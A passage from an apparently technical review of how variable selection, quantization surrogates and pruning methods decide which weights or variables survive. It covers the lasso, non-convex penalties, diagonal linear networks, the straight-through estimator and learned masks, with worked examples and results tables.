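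They also proved that, when the number of variables is fixed, this condition is almost exactly what the lasso needs to recover every sign correctly. If the sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that it does so approaches 1 as data accumulate, given a suitable λ. If the condition keeps failing, this probability does not approach 1, even with the best λ chosen after seeing the data, because more data does not remove the bias.

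The condition holds when correlations are weak enough. With q relevant variables, it is sufficient for every pairwise correlation to be comfortably below 1/(2q − 1), which is 1/3 for two relevant variables but only about 0.05 for ten. To see how often the condition holds more generally, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each setting from a distribution centered on uncorrelated variables. When one variable in eight was relevant, the condition held for every matrix with 8 variables, 83% of those with 32 and 20% of those with 256. When half were relevant, it held for 34% of the matrices with 8 variables and for none with 64 or more. The condition may hold more or less often in real data, and nobody can check it directly without knowing which variables are relevant.

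The lasso usually errs by including too many variables. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes its many false positives in high dimensions to how restrictive the irrepresentable condition becomes there. Zhao and Yu attribute the problem to shrinkage, in which the penalty makes the relevant coefficients too small and correlated irrelevant variables enter the model to compensate. This suggests penalizing large coefficients less.

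### Thresholds, reweighting and non-convex penalties

The simplest remedy is to run the lasso, discard small coefficients and refit. In the three-variable example at λ = 0.2, any cutoff between 0.14 and 0.71 removes x₃, and refitting restores the other two coefficients to 1. At λ = 0.5, however, x₃ has the largest coefficient, so any cutoff that removes it also removes the other two variables. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), thresholding and refitting can often improve the selection under much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition. The method requires choosing a cutoff as well as λ.

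Reweighted L1, proposed by Candès and colleagues, solves the L1 problem several times. After each round it gives variable j a new penalty weight of 1/(|bⱼ| + ε), which penalizes large coefficients less and small ones more. In the three-variable example with λ = 0.14, the first round gives coefficients of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. With ε = 0.1 the new weights are 1.11, 1.11 and 5. Raising the coefficient on x₃ by one unit now adds 5 to the weighted penalty, while shrinking the other two coefficients by 0.6 each removes only 0.6 × (1.11 + 1.11) = 1.33, so x₃ drops out in the second round.

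Candès and colleagues illustrate the method on a signal with 512 entries, 130 of them nonzero, which they reconstructed from 256 random measurements. Plain L1 missed 15 of the nonzero entries and gave nonzero values to 141 entries that should have been zero. One reweighting reduced these errors to 6 and 132, and a second recovered the signal perfectly.

Reweighting can also make a mistake permanent. In the problem with two equations, the first round returns (1/3, 0, 1/3), which gives b₂ a weight of 1/ε. The next round can find the right answer only if the weight on b₂ is less than a third of the other two weights combined. But b₂ now has the largest weight, so every later round repeats the error. This happens because the algorithm looks for a local minimum of a non-convex penalty, Σ log(|bⱼ| + ε). A smaller ε brings this penalty closer to L0, but Candès and colleagues warn that it also makes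 the algorithm more likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. They recommend an ε slightly below the expected size of the nonzero entries.

Two other non-convex penalties, the minimax concave penalty (MCP) and the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD), stop growing altogether once a coefficient is large enough. Both rise with slope λ near zero, as L1 does. MCP's slope at a coefficient of size t is λ − t/a, until it reaches zero at t = aλ. SCAD's slope stays at λ until t = λ, then falls steadily to zero at t = aλ. The setting a controls how soon the penalty flattens. If the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are in the flat region, lowering them slightly doesn't reduce the penalty, so bringing in x₃ only increases it. The correct solution (1, 1, 0) is therefore a minimum, with no shrinkage, whenever aλ is at most 1.

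The correct solution may not be the only minimum. Suppose MCP has a = 3 and λ = 0.3, and a search has selected only x₃, with its best coefficient of 1.2. Raising the coefficient of x₁ from zero would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.28 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.3, so the search stays where it is. The objective there is 0.415, compared with 0.27 at the correct solution. Setting a = 7 removes this local minimum, because the penalty then curves downward by at most 1/7, or 0.143, while the loss curves upward by at least 0.151 in every direction, so their sum is convex and has a single minimum. But the tradeoff between trainability and crispness remains, because the flat region now starts at 7λ instead of 3λ, and true coefficients must be larger, or λ smaller, to avoid shrinkage.

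Loh and Wainwright extend this reasoning to cases with more variables than observations, where the loss is flat in some directions and the total can't be convex. Their theorem for SCAD and MCP requires that

- the penalty's downward curvature is less than the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix;
- the number of observations is at least a constant times k log p, for k relevant variables out of p;
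- every true coefficient exceeds a minimum size.

With suitable settings, the problem then has exactly one stationary point with high probability, and this point is the least-squares fit on the true variables. This result does not need the irrepresentable condition, but the theorem still requires it for a log-sum penalty, which never becomes completely flat. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the paper's simulations the method often succeeded when the curvature requirement failed.

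### Sparse selection without a penalty

Gradient descent can produce much the same bias with no penalty in the objective. In a diagonal linear network, each regression coefficient is a product of two parameters, bⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, and both are trained on the squared error ½‖y − Xb‖². The network can represent the same predictions as ordinary linear regression. Training starts with every uⱼ at √2 · α, for a tiny α, and every vⱼ at zero.

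The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so small coefficients grow slowly at first. Let gⱼ be the inner product of xⱼ with the current residual, y − Xb. While all the coefficients are tiny, gⱼ is nearly constant, and with very small steps

bⱼ(t) = α² sinh(2gⱼt).

This is exponential growth at rate 2gⱼ, so modest differences in gⱼ become large differences in size. In the three-variable example the initial values of g are 1, 1 and 1.2. With α = 10⁻⁶, if these rates held until the coefficient of x₃ reached 0.5, the other two would still be at 0.005.

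*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole training run in the limit as α approaches zero. When time is measured in units of ln(1/α), the coefficients stay constant for long periods and change in sudden jumps. Between jumps, they sit at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Each saddle is the best fit to the data using only the variables whose coefficients are nonzero there. The next jump depends on a running total of gⱼ over time for each variable. A variable's coefficient can become positive when its total reaches 1, or negative when it reaches −1.

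In the example, the total for x₃ reaches 1 at time 1/1.2 = 0.83, and its coefficient jumps to 1.2. The totals for x₁ and x₂ are 0.83 at that point and then rise more slowly, at a rate of 0.28, because x₃ already explains part of y. They reach 1 at time 1.43, when the network jumps to (1, 1, 0), dropping x₃. The network passes through the same two supports as best-subset regression and never settles on all three variables.

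That success depends on clean data and enough observations. If y contains noise, the least-squares coefficient of x₃ is slightly positive about half the time, and in those cases x₃ stays in the network after the second jump. Pesme and Flammarion prove that when there are more variables than observations, training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm. For the problem with two equations, that fit is (1/3, 0, 1/3), which is the wrong answer. The initial values of g are 3, 2 and 3, so b₁ and b₃ grow first and fit the data completely before b₂ can start growing.

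An ordinary linear model trained from zero on those two equations ends instead at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, (3/11, 2/11, 3/11), where no coefficient is zero. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review, stresses that the L1 effect appears only in networks with more than one layer. Rewriting each coefficient as a product is therefore enough to change which variables training selects. Pruning methods that multiply each weight by a trainable mask use a similar product.

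### Training time as a penalty

The jumps are closely related to the continuous lasso path, though they look quite different. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2026) averages the network's coefficients from the start of training up to rescaled time s. In the limit of small initialization, this average solves the lasso with λ = 1/s, provided that a monotonicity condition holds. Stopping earlier thus corresponds to a stronger penalty.

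The example confirms this. By time s = 2, the network has spent 0.595 time units with the coefficient on x₃ at 1.2 and 0.571 units with those on x₁ and x₂ at 1. Averaged over the 2 time units, the coefficients are 0.36 for x₃ and 0.29 for each of the others, the same as the lasso coefficients at λ = 0.5 in the table. The network has already dropped x₃ by then, but the average still includes the earlier period when it used x₃, which matches the lasso's nonzero coefficient.

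Osher and colleagues had already studied the same limiting process as a statistical method. They proved that its average follows the lasso path if variables enter and never leave, but the example doesn't meet this condition. It does meet Berthier's, which requires each lasso coefficient divided by λ to move in only one direction as λ falls. For x₃ this ratio rises from 0 to 5/7 and then stays there. Berthier's condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four variables and three observations. When it fails, the average is only an approximate solution, and Berthier bounds the error by a measure of how badly the condition fails. In the random problems that the paper plots, the average's lasso objective was always within 4% of the minimum.

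Unlike its average, the process does not shrink the coefficients it selects. Osher and colleagues show that stopping it at the right time gives the least-squares fit on the true variables. However, this guarantee requires nearly the same irrepresentable condition as the lasso, as well as strong enough true coefficients, so the process can still select the wrong variables.

These results describe the limit in which the initial weights shrink to zero, but real networks start with weights of finite size. Pesme and Flammarion give no rate at which training approaches this limit, and they report that in experiments the match between the two worsens quickly after each saddle.

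The starting values also affect which variables are selected. If the u for x₃ starts near α^1.3 instead of α, its running total has to reach 1.3 before it can grow, which would take until time 1.3/1.2 = 1.08. But x₁ and x₂ enter at time 1 and fit y exactly, so x₃ never enters. Pesme and Flammarion note that such a start replaces the L1 norm with a weighted version. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* that in networks with three or more layers, such weights arise even when all the parameters start at a similar scale. The time a variable takes to enter is a distance divided by a speed. The relative sizes and signs of its starting parameters determine the distance, and its inner product with the residual determines the speed. Two random seeds can therefore lead to different supports on the same data when more than one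 set of coefficients fits it perfectly.

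## Quantized weights: whether the choice of surrogate gradient matters

Quantization restricts a network's weights to a small set of values, such as four for 2-bit weights or two for 1-bit weights. Its main purpose is to save memory, but it can also determine which connections the network keeps. If the allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, a weight of 0 removes a connection. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses these three values so that people can extract logical rules from the trained network.

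Rounding is a step function, so training usually relies on a surrogate gradient, most often the straight-through estimator, which takes the slope to be 1 everywhere. Researchers have proposed many other shapes for the surrogate, and there is now a theorem about when the shape matters.

### Training with a hidden weight

The usual procedure stores a full-precision number w behind each weight. At each training step, the computer

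1. rounds w to the nearest allowed value, Q(w);
2. runs the network with Q(w) and finds the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(w);
3. multiplies this derivative by the slope of the surrogate and by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from w.

*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) explains that the hidden weight preserves small updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

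Suppose the allowed values are 0 and 1, the loss is ½(Q(w) − 0.8)², η is 0.1 and w starts at 0.31. The rounded weight is 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(w) is −0.8, and the straight-through estimator raises w by 0.08 per step, to 0.39, 0.47 and 0.55. The network's output does not change until w crosses 0.5, when Q(w) jumps to 1 and the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.02.

The derivative is now +0.2, so w falls by 0.02 per step. At 0.49 it rounds to 0 again, and the next step takes it up to 0.57. From then on, Q(w) repeats a cycle of four steps at 1 and one step at 0. Its average is 0.8, the best unrounded value, but whether the final weight is 0 or 1 depends on when training stops. A smaller learning rate would make w move less per step, but Q(w) would still jump between 0 and 1. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) cites evidence that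 such oscillations slow training, but conjectures that the estimator is good enough for a wide range of networks.

### Why the shape may not matter

Many alternative surrogates match the rounding staircase more closely, with a steep slope near each rounding boundary and a gentle one in between. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) describe 15 proposals in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* and argue that the closer match has almost no benefit for weights.

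Their argument starts from the fact that the derivative of the loss depends only on the rounded weights, so while w stays between two boundaries, the surrogate affects only how fast w moves. For example, a surrogate could have slope 0.5 in the middle half of each interval between boundaries and 1.5 in the outer quarters. In the example above, with η = 0.01 and w starting at 0.25, this surrogate moves w by 0.012 per step, so w crosses 0.5 on the 21st step. With the straight-through estimator, w would need 32 steps from the same point, but it would also cross on the 21st step if it started at 0.375 with a learning rate of 0.0075.

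These adjusted values follow from a general formula. Let s(w) be the slope of the surrogate, Δ the distance between boundaries and b any boundary. Then

α = Δ / ∫ du/s(u), with the integral taken over one interval, and

M(w) = b + α ∫ du/s(u), with the integral taken from b to w.

Under plain gradient descent, the straight-through estimator behaves like the other surrogate if its learning rate is αη and each hidden weight starts at M(w) instead of w. In the example, α is 0.75 and M(0.25) is 0.375. The map M does not move any boundary, so both networks start with the same rounded weights.

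The theorem limits how far each hidden weight in the straight-through network can drift from M(w), where w is its counterpart in the other network. At each step, the gap grows by at most the sum of two terms. The first is αη times the difference between the two networks' loss derivatives, which is zero as long as all their rounded weights agree. The second is of order η², which is small compared with the weight updates, of order η, when the learning rate is small. The proof requires a surrogate whose slope stays between two positive bounds, changes gradually and has the same pattern in every interval. The two-slope example changes slope too abruptly to qualify, but it works in the same way.

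The two networks match less closely once a weight crosses a boundary at different times in each. Their loss derivatives then differ, and the difference can spread to other weights. Schoenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is greater in large networks, but note that any small change to the training settings poses the same risk.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, needs neither adjustment because it divides each update by a running measure of the size of recent derivatives. At a small learning rate, w barely moves over those steps, so the surrogate multiplies both the update and the measure by nearly the same slope, and the division cancels it.

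### Testing the equivalence

Schoenbauer and colleagues trained networks with 2-bit weights and a surrogate built from tanh curves, then changed one setting and trained again. The table gives the percentage of final rounded weights that matched those from the original run. The digit classifier is a small three-layer network, and the ImageNet classifier is ResNet-50, a standard image network. "GD" means gradient descent with momentum, which the theory also covers.

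| Change | Digits, GD | Digits, Adam | ImageNet, GD | ImageNet, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through, adjusted if the theorem requires it | 98.3 | 94.4 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| Straight-through, not adjusted | 96.5 | – | 67.5 | – |
| Same surrogate, learning rate 1% higher | 98.7 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 |

The digit results fit the theorem well. On ImageNet, nearly a third of the weights differed between the two runs under gradient descent, even though the runs were identical for the first 10 of 100 epochs (passes through the data). The adjustments raised agreement by only 1.4 points, which is weak support for the formula at that scale. Accuracy was slightly higher with the straight-through version, at 69.8% against 68.8% when both used gradient descent and 70.0% against 69.4% when both used Adam.

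Someone who wanted to interpret individual weights would care that so many differed. But raising the learning rate by 1% also changed about a quarter of them, so much of the disagreement probably reflects training's general sensitivity to small changes. To detect a structural bias, researchers would have to train repeatedly with each surrogate and check whether the same weights differed each time.

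In *StableQAT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report larger differences in performance. Their surrogate has a slope of about 0.035 at each allowed value and 1 at the boundaries. They trained 3-bit versions of a Llama language model with about a billion parameters and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 10 billion tokens of text, their surrogate scored 45.2 and a leading straight-through method scored 38.9. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 20 billion tokens, their surrogate scored 60.1 and the straight-through method scored 59.6.

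The theorem suggests that the gap should be larger at the higher learning rate, not the lower one. Unadjusted starting weights could explain the gap under gradient descent but not under Adam. Still, both methods scored far lower in the shorter run, so the surrogate may mainly have affected how quickly the model recovered from rounding. Chen and colleagues also found that the straight-through method varied more across seeds and learning rates and sometimes collapsed.

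### Thresholds on activations

The theorem covers weights but not activations. A hidden weight persists from one training step to the next, so changing its starting point can offset a change in its speed. Activations don't persist, because the network recomputes them for every input. A surrogate for an activation threshold rescales the gradient reaching all the earlier weights by a different factor for each input, so no single adjustment to a weight can undo the rescaling.

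*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* gives a separate justification for using surrogate gradients with quantized activations, but only for a network with two linear layers and Gaussian inputs. Sparse autoencoders also apply thresholds to activations, and in that case one can interpret the surrogate as a kernel-density estimate of a true gradient.

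Surrogates with zero slope outside some range are another exception, because a hidden weight that leaves the range stops changing. The straight-through estimator cannot reproduce this, but a version clipped to a suitable range can.

### The straight-through estimator as a limit

The theorem holds the forward pass fixed and varies the surrogate. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*, do the reverse, softening the forward pass and leaving the straight-through update alone. Their method relies on the proximal map of a penalty Ψ, defined as

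prox(u) = the value of w that minimizes Ψ(w) + ½(w − u)².

The map moves u toward values with a lower penalty while keeping it close to its original value. For an L1 penalty of strength 1, it maps 3 to 2, as in the earlier single-weight example, and maps everything between −1 and 1 to 0.

PARQ's penalty consists of straight segments that meet in a corner at each allowed value. The segments get steeper away from zero, which makes the penalty convex. If the allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, the penalty is a|w| up to |w| = 1 and infinite beyond. A weight can stay at a corner for a whole range of loss derivatives, but it can stay between corners only if the derivative has one exact value. Weights therefore tend to collect at the corners.

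At each step, the algorithm updates a hidden weight u and computes the visible weight w from it:

u ← u − η · (derivative of the loss at w)

w ← prox(u), using the penalty γλΨ.

Here γ is the sum of all the step sizes so far, so the penalty grows during training. Suppose λa = 0.5 and we measure the hidden weight as v = u/γ. For positive v, the visible weight is 0 when v is below 0.5 and 1 when v is above 0.5 + 1/γ, with a straight ramp in between. The ramp narrows from a width of 1 at γ = 1 to 0.01 at γ = 100, and in the limit it becomes a hard threshold at 0.5.

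The update to u already has the straight-through form, because it uses the derivative at w without multiplying by the slope of the map from u to w. Once that map becomes rounding, the algorithm is the straight-through estimator. On this account, the estimator uses the exact derivative of the loss at the rounded weight, rather than a false derivative of the rounding function, and u is a running total of past derivatives.

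Jin and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss, the expected penalized objective at step t is within a constant times ln(t)/√t of its minimum. This bound applies to the latest weights. Earlier guarantees applied to the average of the weights over training, which is usually not quantized even if the weights at every step are.

However, neural network losses are not convex, and the penalized minimum can itself be wrong. With the loss ½(w − 0.8)² and λa = 0.5, the minimum is at 0.3, which isn't an allowed value. A stronger penalty shrinks it toward 0, as in the lasso, and no strength moves it to 1, even though rounding to 1 gives a lower loss than rounding to 0.

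The practical version of PARQ estimates the allowed values from the hidden weights during training. It also anneals the ramps, raising their slope from 1 to infinity on a fixed schedule, so every weight subject to quantization ends exactly at an allowed value.

### Accuracy and guarantees

Jin and colleagues compared PARQ with the straight-through estimator and with BinaryRelax, which hardens gradually like PARQ but does not correspond to a convex penalty. The table shows some of their test accuracies, averaged over three runs. DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S are small image transformers, and "ternary" means that each weight has three allowed values.

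| Network and dataset | Weights | Full precision | Straight-through | BinaryRelax | PARQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1-bit | 91.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 1-bit | 93.1 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1-bit | 75.6 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4-bit | 75.6 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 1-bit | 79.8 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
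| DeiT-Ti, ImageNet | Ternary | 71.9 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 61.0 |

PARQ gained up to about one point over the straight-through estimator at 1 bit and very little at 4 bits, and it sometimes did worse. BinaryRelax often did as well as PARQ, which suggests that gradual hardening may matter more than convexity. These results don't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the methods use different forward passes.

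The follow-up paper *Quantization through Piecewise-Affine Regularization* (Ma and Xiao, 2025) examines how many weights such a penalty quantizes without a final rounding step. It proves that, with n training examples and d parameters, at least a fraction 1 − n/d of the parameters take allowed values at any critical point of the penalized loss. For a parameter to remain unquantized, the derivative of the loss with respect to it must equal a particular number, and n examples generally allow at most n such conditions to hold at once. In simulations with 20 examples and 200 parameters, the quantized fraction stayed above the predicted 90% for penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 100. The theorem assumes a smooth model and continuously distributed data, and it guarantees nothing when there are at least as many examples as parameters.

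Ma and Xiao also prove that, in linear regression, suitable penalties of this type match the lasso's usual error bound up to a constant factor. With n samples, s relevant variables out of d, and noise of size σ, this bound on the error in the coefficients is of order σ√(s log(d)/n). As with the lasso, a small error does not guarantee that the method selects the right variables.

### Separate forward and backward temperatures

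The strongest evidence that tuning the surrogate matters comes from discrete activations and choices, which the equivalence theorem does not cover. A common version of the straight-through estimator samples one option from a softmax in the forward pass and sends the gradient back through the same softmax at the same temperature. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate temperature for each pass.

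Suppose a unit chooses between two options whose scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost always picks the higher-scoring option, but the slope of the softmax is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Using a temperature of 0.7 for the backward pass raises the slope to 0.07, while keeping 0.1 for the forward pass leaves the choice almost deterministic.

Those were the best temperatures for a clothing-image classifier with two layers of 200 binary neurons. At the end of training, 11% of its neurons received negligible gradients, compared with 47% for the single-temperature version and 60% for a variant that adds random noise to the scores. An autoencoder that compressed digits into discrete codes did best with the opposite arrangement, 2.0 forward and 0.5 backward. It used nearly all of its codes, while the other methods used a small share.

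The separate temperatures gave the new method an extra setting to tune, and changing the forward temperature alters the network's behavior as well as its gradients. But Shah and colleagues also varied just the backward temperature in the binary network. Raising it weakened the gradients overall but spread them across more neurons, so the surrogate alone affected which neurons could keep learning.

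## Pruning: masks learned together with weights

Pruning, like three-valued quantization, removes connections by setting weights to zero, but it lets the remaining weights take any value. To choose the mask, some researchers train random gates, others train smooth gates and gradually harden them, and others train no gates and delete the smallest weights on a schedule.

### Random gates that can shut completely

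Because the L0 penalty has no useful slope, Louizos and colleagues penalize the expected number of open gates instead. Each gate has a trainable number, log α, which controls how likely it is to open. On every forward pass, the computer draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

v = 1.2s − 0.1

z = min(1, max(0, v)).

Here s is a smooth version of a coin flip, with values strictly between 0 and 1 and a temperature β, set to 2/3 in the paper's experiments. The hard concrete gate z is s stretched to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped to [0, 1], so it is exactly 0 or exactly 1 on many draws.

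The gate is at least partly open when v is above 0, which means that s is above 1/12, or log(s/(1 − s)) > −log 11. In terms of u, the condition is log u − log(1 − u) > −(log α + β log 11). The left side exceeds −c with probability sigmoid(c), so

P(z > 0) = sigmoid(log α + β log 11) ≈ sigmoid(log α + 1.6).

The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. It is smooth in log α even though the gates can be exactly zero.

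A gate with log α = −1 is exactly 0 on 35% of draws, exactly 1 on 7%, and in between on the other 58%. For instance, u = 0.2 gives z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z = 0.12, and u = 0.95 gives z = 1. The gate is nonzero with probability 0.65, so it adds 0.65λ to the penalty. The gradient of the task loss reaches log α only on the in-between draws, but these are common enough for training to work.

After training, each gate takes the fixed value 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, clipped to the same range, instead of a random draw. For this gate the value is 0.22. A fixed gate is exactly zero only if log α is below −2.4, but a gate just above that cutoff was exactly zero on 69% of training passes, so the network can be much sparser during training than afterwards.

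Louizos and colleagues gave one gate to every input pixel and hidden unit of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With a single penalty strength, training kept 219 inputs, 214 units in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with a test error of 1.4%. With a separate strength for each layer, it kept 266 inputs and 88 and 33 hidden units, with an error of 1.8%. The penalty counts weights, and shutting off a pixel removes 300 of them, compared with 10 for a unit in the last hidden layer. A single strength therefore penalizes pixels most, so the surviving structure depends partly on how the researcher weights the penalty.

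### A sigmoid mask that hardens

*Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) replaces random gates with deterministic ones. Each weight has a gate sigmoid(s/τ), and the penalty is λ times the sum of the gates. During training, the temperature τ falls from 1 to 1/200 by a constant factor per step. At the end, a hard threshold keeps only the weights with positive s.

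In their tests, λ had little effect on how many weights survived, while the starting value of s had a strong effect. This is because annealing pushes each gate toward 0 or 1 depending on the sign of s. As τ falls from 1 to 1/200, a gate whose s stays at −0.02 goes from 0.495 to 0.018, while one whose s stays at +0.02 goes from 0.505 to 0.982. If s starts slightly below zero, the weight is pruned unless the task loss pushes s above zero before the gate hardens.

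Savarese and colleagues measured how many weights each method could remove from ResNet-20, a small image network, while staying within two points of its original accuracy. Their annealed mask removed 94.4%, gradual magnitude pruning 86% and hard concrete gates 13.6%. For hard concrete, they sampled several masks and kept the best, because accuracy with the usual fixed gates was close to chance at high sparsity. The large improvement from sampling suggests that the mismatch between training and use caused much of the accuracy loss. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials respond to loads, keeps the hard concrete formula but draws random gates only on the first training pass.

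Annealed masks are still in use. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) lowers two temperatures during training, one for the softness of the mask and one for the randomness of its samples. But the effect of a temperature τ depends on the scale of the scores s, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. Savarese and colleagues' method also doesn't let the user set the final sparsity directly. *LaPrune* (Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by fixing the sum of the mask entries and the sum of their squares. If a mask has 10 entries that sum to 2, their squares sum to 0.4 when every entry is 0.2, and to 2 when two entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The user chooses a sum of squares between these extremes, and the method solves for the cutoff and temperature that produce it. Hardening the mask then leaves the number of selected weights unchanged, and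 rescaling the scores has no effect.

### Deleting the smallest weights on a schedule

Gradual magnitude pruning uses a hard mask throughout and never trains it. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, sort the weights in each layer by absolute value every few hundred steps and mask the smallest. The masked fraction rises from zero to a target F over the pruning period:

masked fraction = F · (1 − (1 − p)³),

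where p is the share of the period that has passed. With a target of 90%, the schedule removes 52% of the weights in the first quarter of the period and 79% by the halfway point. The last quarter removes only about 1%. Zhu and Gupta reason that redundant connections are plentiful at first, and that the network needs time to recover once they become scarce. Their image classifier at 87.5% sparsity suffered a near-total collapse in accuracy partway through pruning, then recovered almost as quickly, ending at 74.6% against 78.1% for the full network.

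The shape of the schedule matters most at extreme sparsity. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) pruned ResNet-20 to 99% sparsity and reached 62.7% accuracy with the cubic schedule, 47.6% with a linear one and 39.9% with a step schedule. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) also found the cubic schedule better than a linear one when removing 60% of a language model's weights.

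Zhu and Gupta also found that pruning a large MobileNet, an image network designed for phones, gave higher accuracy than training a narrower one that had the same number of weights from the start. After 90% pruning, the large network had 0.46 million weights left and reached 61.8% accuracy, while the narrower one reached 50.6%.

### Why a mask times a weight acts like an L1 penalty

Another approach lets the mask take any real value and never rounds it. Each weight is a product x = mw, as in diagonal linear networks, and ordinary weight decay penalizes the squares of both factors. Since (|m| − |w|)² cannot be negative,

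(m² + w²)/2 ≥ |mw| = |x|,

with equality when |m| = |w| = √|x|. For x = 4, the split 2 × 2 costs 4, while 4 × 1 costs 8.5. At the best split, a squared penalty on the factors is exactly an L1 penalty on the product. Ziyin and Wang's method *spred* (2023) trains networks this way.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2024), in *Mask in the Mirror*, point out that spred clearly outperforms training with an explicit L1 penalty, although the two objectives have the same minimum. They look for the reason in the path that training takes. If the loss is f(mw) + λ(m² + w²) and the steps are very small, the chain rule gives

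dx/dt = −√(4x² + D²) · [f′(x) + 4λx/√(4x² + D²)],

where D = m² − w². The square root is the weight's speed, and the second term in the brackets is the effective pull of the penalty. Weight decay shrinks D exponentially, which changes that pull. With λ = 0.01, it has the following values.

| D | Pull on a weight of 0.01 | Pull on a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

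The pull is roughly proportional to the weight when D is large, as with an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights), and the same for both weights when D is small, as with an L1 penalty. Small weights are therefore pulled only weakly until the network has had time to learn which of them are useful, whereas an explicit L1 penalty pulls on all of them at full strength from the start.

This preference persists after the decay stops, because D stays small. Jacobs and Burkholz prove that if the total decay over training is finite and the loss is convex, training converges to a minimizer of the original loss, without the penalty. In linear regression with more variables than observations, they show that this minimizer is the perfect fit with the smallest value of a function that lies between the L2 and L1 penalties, and is closer to L1 the smaller the final D. Even the fit with the smallest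 L1 norm can contain the wrong variables, as in the earlier problem with two equations.

Getting close to L1 also slows the guaranteed convergence. Under an extra condition on the loss, they prove that the loss falls exponentially, with a guaranteed rate proportional to the smallest final D. Reducing D from 1 to 0.001 makes that rate a thousand times slower, which is the familiar tradeoff between trainability and crispness. The theorems do not cover ordinary deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

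### PILoT and its successors

Spred starts with |m| = |w|, so D is zero and a weight's speed is 2|x|. A weight therefore slows down as it approaches zero and can change sign only through the jumps that large steps and noise produce. Jacobs and Burkholz's method, PILoT, starts with D = 1. It strengthens the decay during the first half of training as long as accuracy is improving and the weights are still too large in total, then weakens it. Jacobs and Burkholz also ran a test with known coefficients, using 40 examples and 100 variables, of which 5 were relevant. PILoT's starting values combined with a decaying penalty recovered the true coefficients, while Spred failed under every penalty schedule they tried.

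The same group has since tried to get the benefit without the mask. Training both factors doubles the number of parameters, although *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), which uses the product to help weights change sign under a fixed mask, cites only about 5% more training time for ResNet-50. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with an extra step, HAM, which follows each ordinary update and multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient. Larger weights then move faster, as they do under the product, but weights near zero still move at normal speed and can change sign.

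The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50, which scores about 77% unpruned. STR learns the threshold below which weights become zero. RiGL starts with a sparse network and repeatedly swaps connections. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only a selected subset. The figures for STR, spred and PILoT come from Jacobs and Burkholz and are for sparsities within one point of the column headings. The rest come from the HAM experiments.

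| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed mask | 73.9 | 71.6 | 68.7 |
| spred | 72.6 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| STR | 76.2 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| PILoT | 75.6 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| RiGL | 75.0 | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| AC/DC | 75.8 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| AC/DC with HAM | 77.2 | 76.7 | 75.5 |

PILoT clearly improves on spred, but it beats STR only at the highest sparsity and never beats AC/DC. Comparisons across the two papers are rough; in the HAM experiments, for example, STR reached only 64.9% at 95% sparsity.

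HAM was less effective for transformers, which are usually trained with a version of Adam. *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026) traces this to Adam. Because Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, it moves all weights by similar amounts and tends to even out their magnitudes, which is the opposite of what pruning needs. HORST feeds Adam's update into the multiplying step. With the same pruning procedure, this raised an image transformer's accuracy at 90% sparsity from 68.9% to 76.8%. The optimizer thus has a structural bias even without a mask or penalty. The supporting theorem covers only linear classifiers and optimizers that approximate Adam's behavior.

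### Simple rules against learned gates

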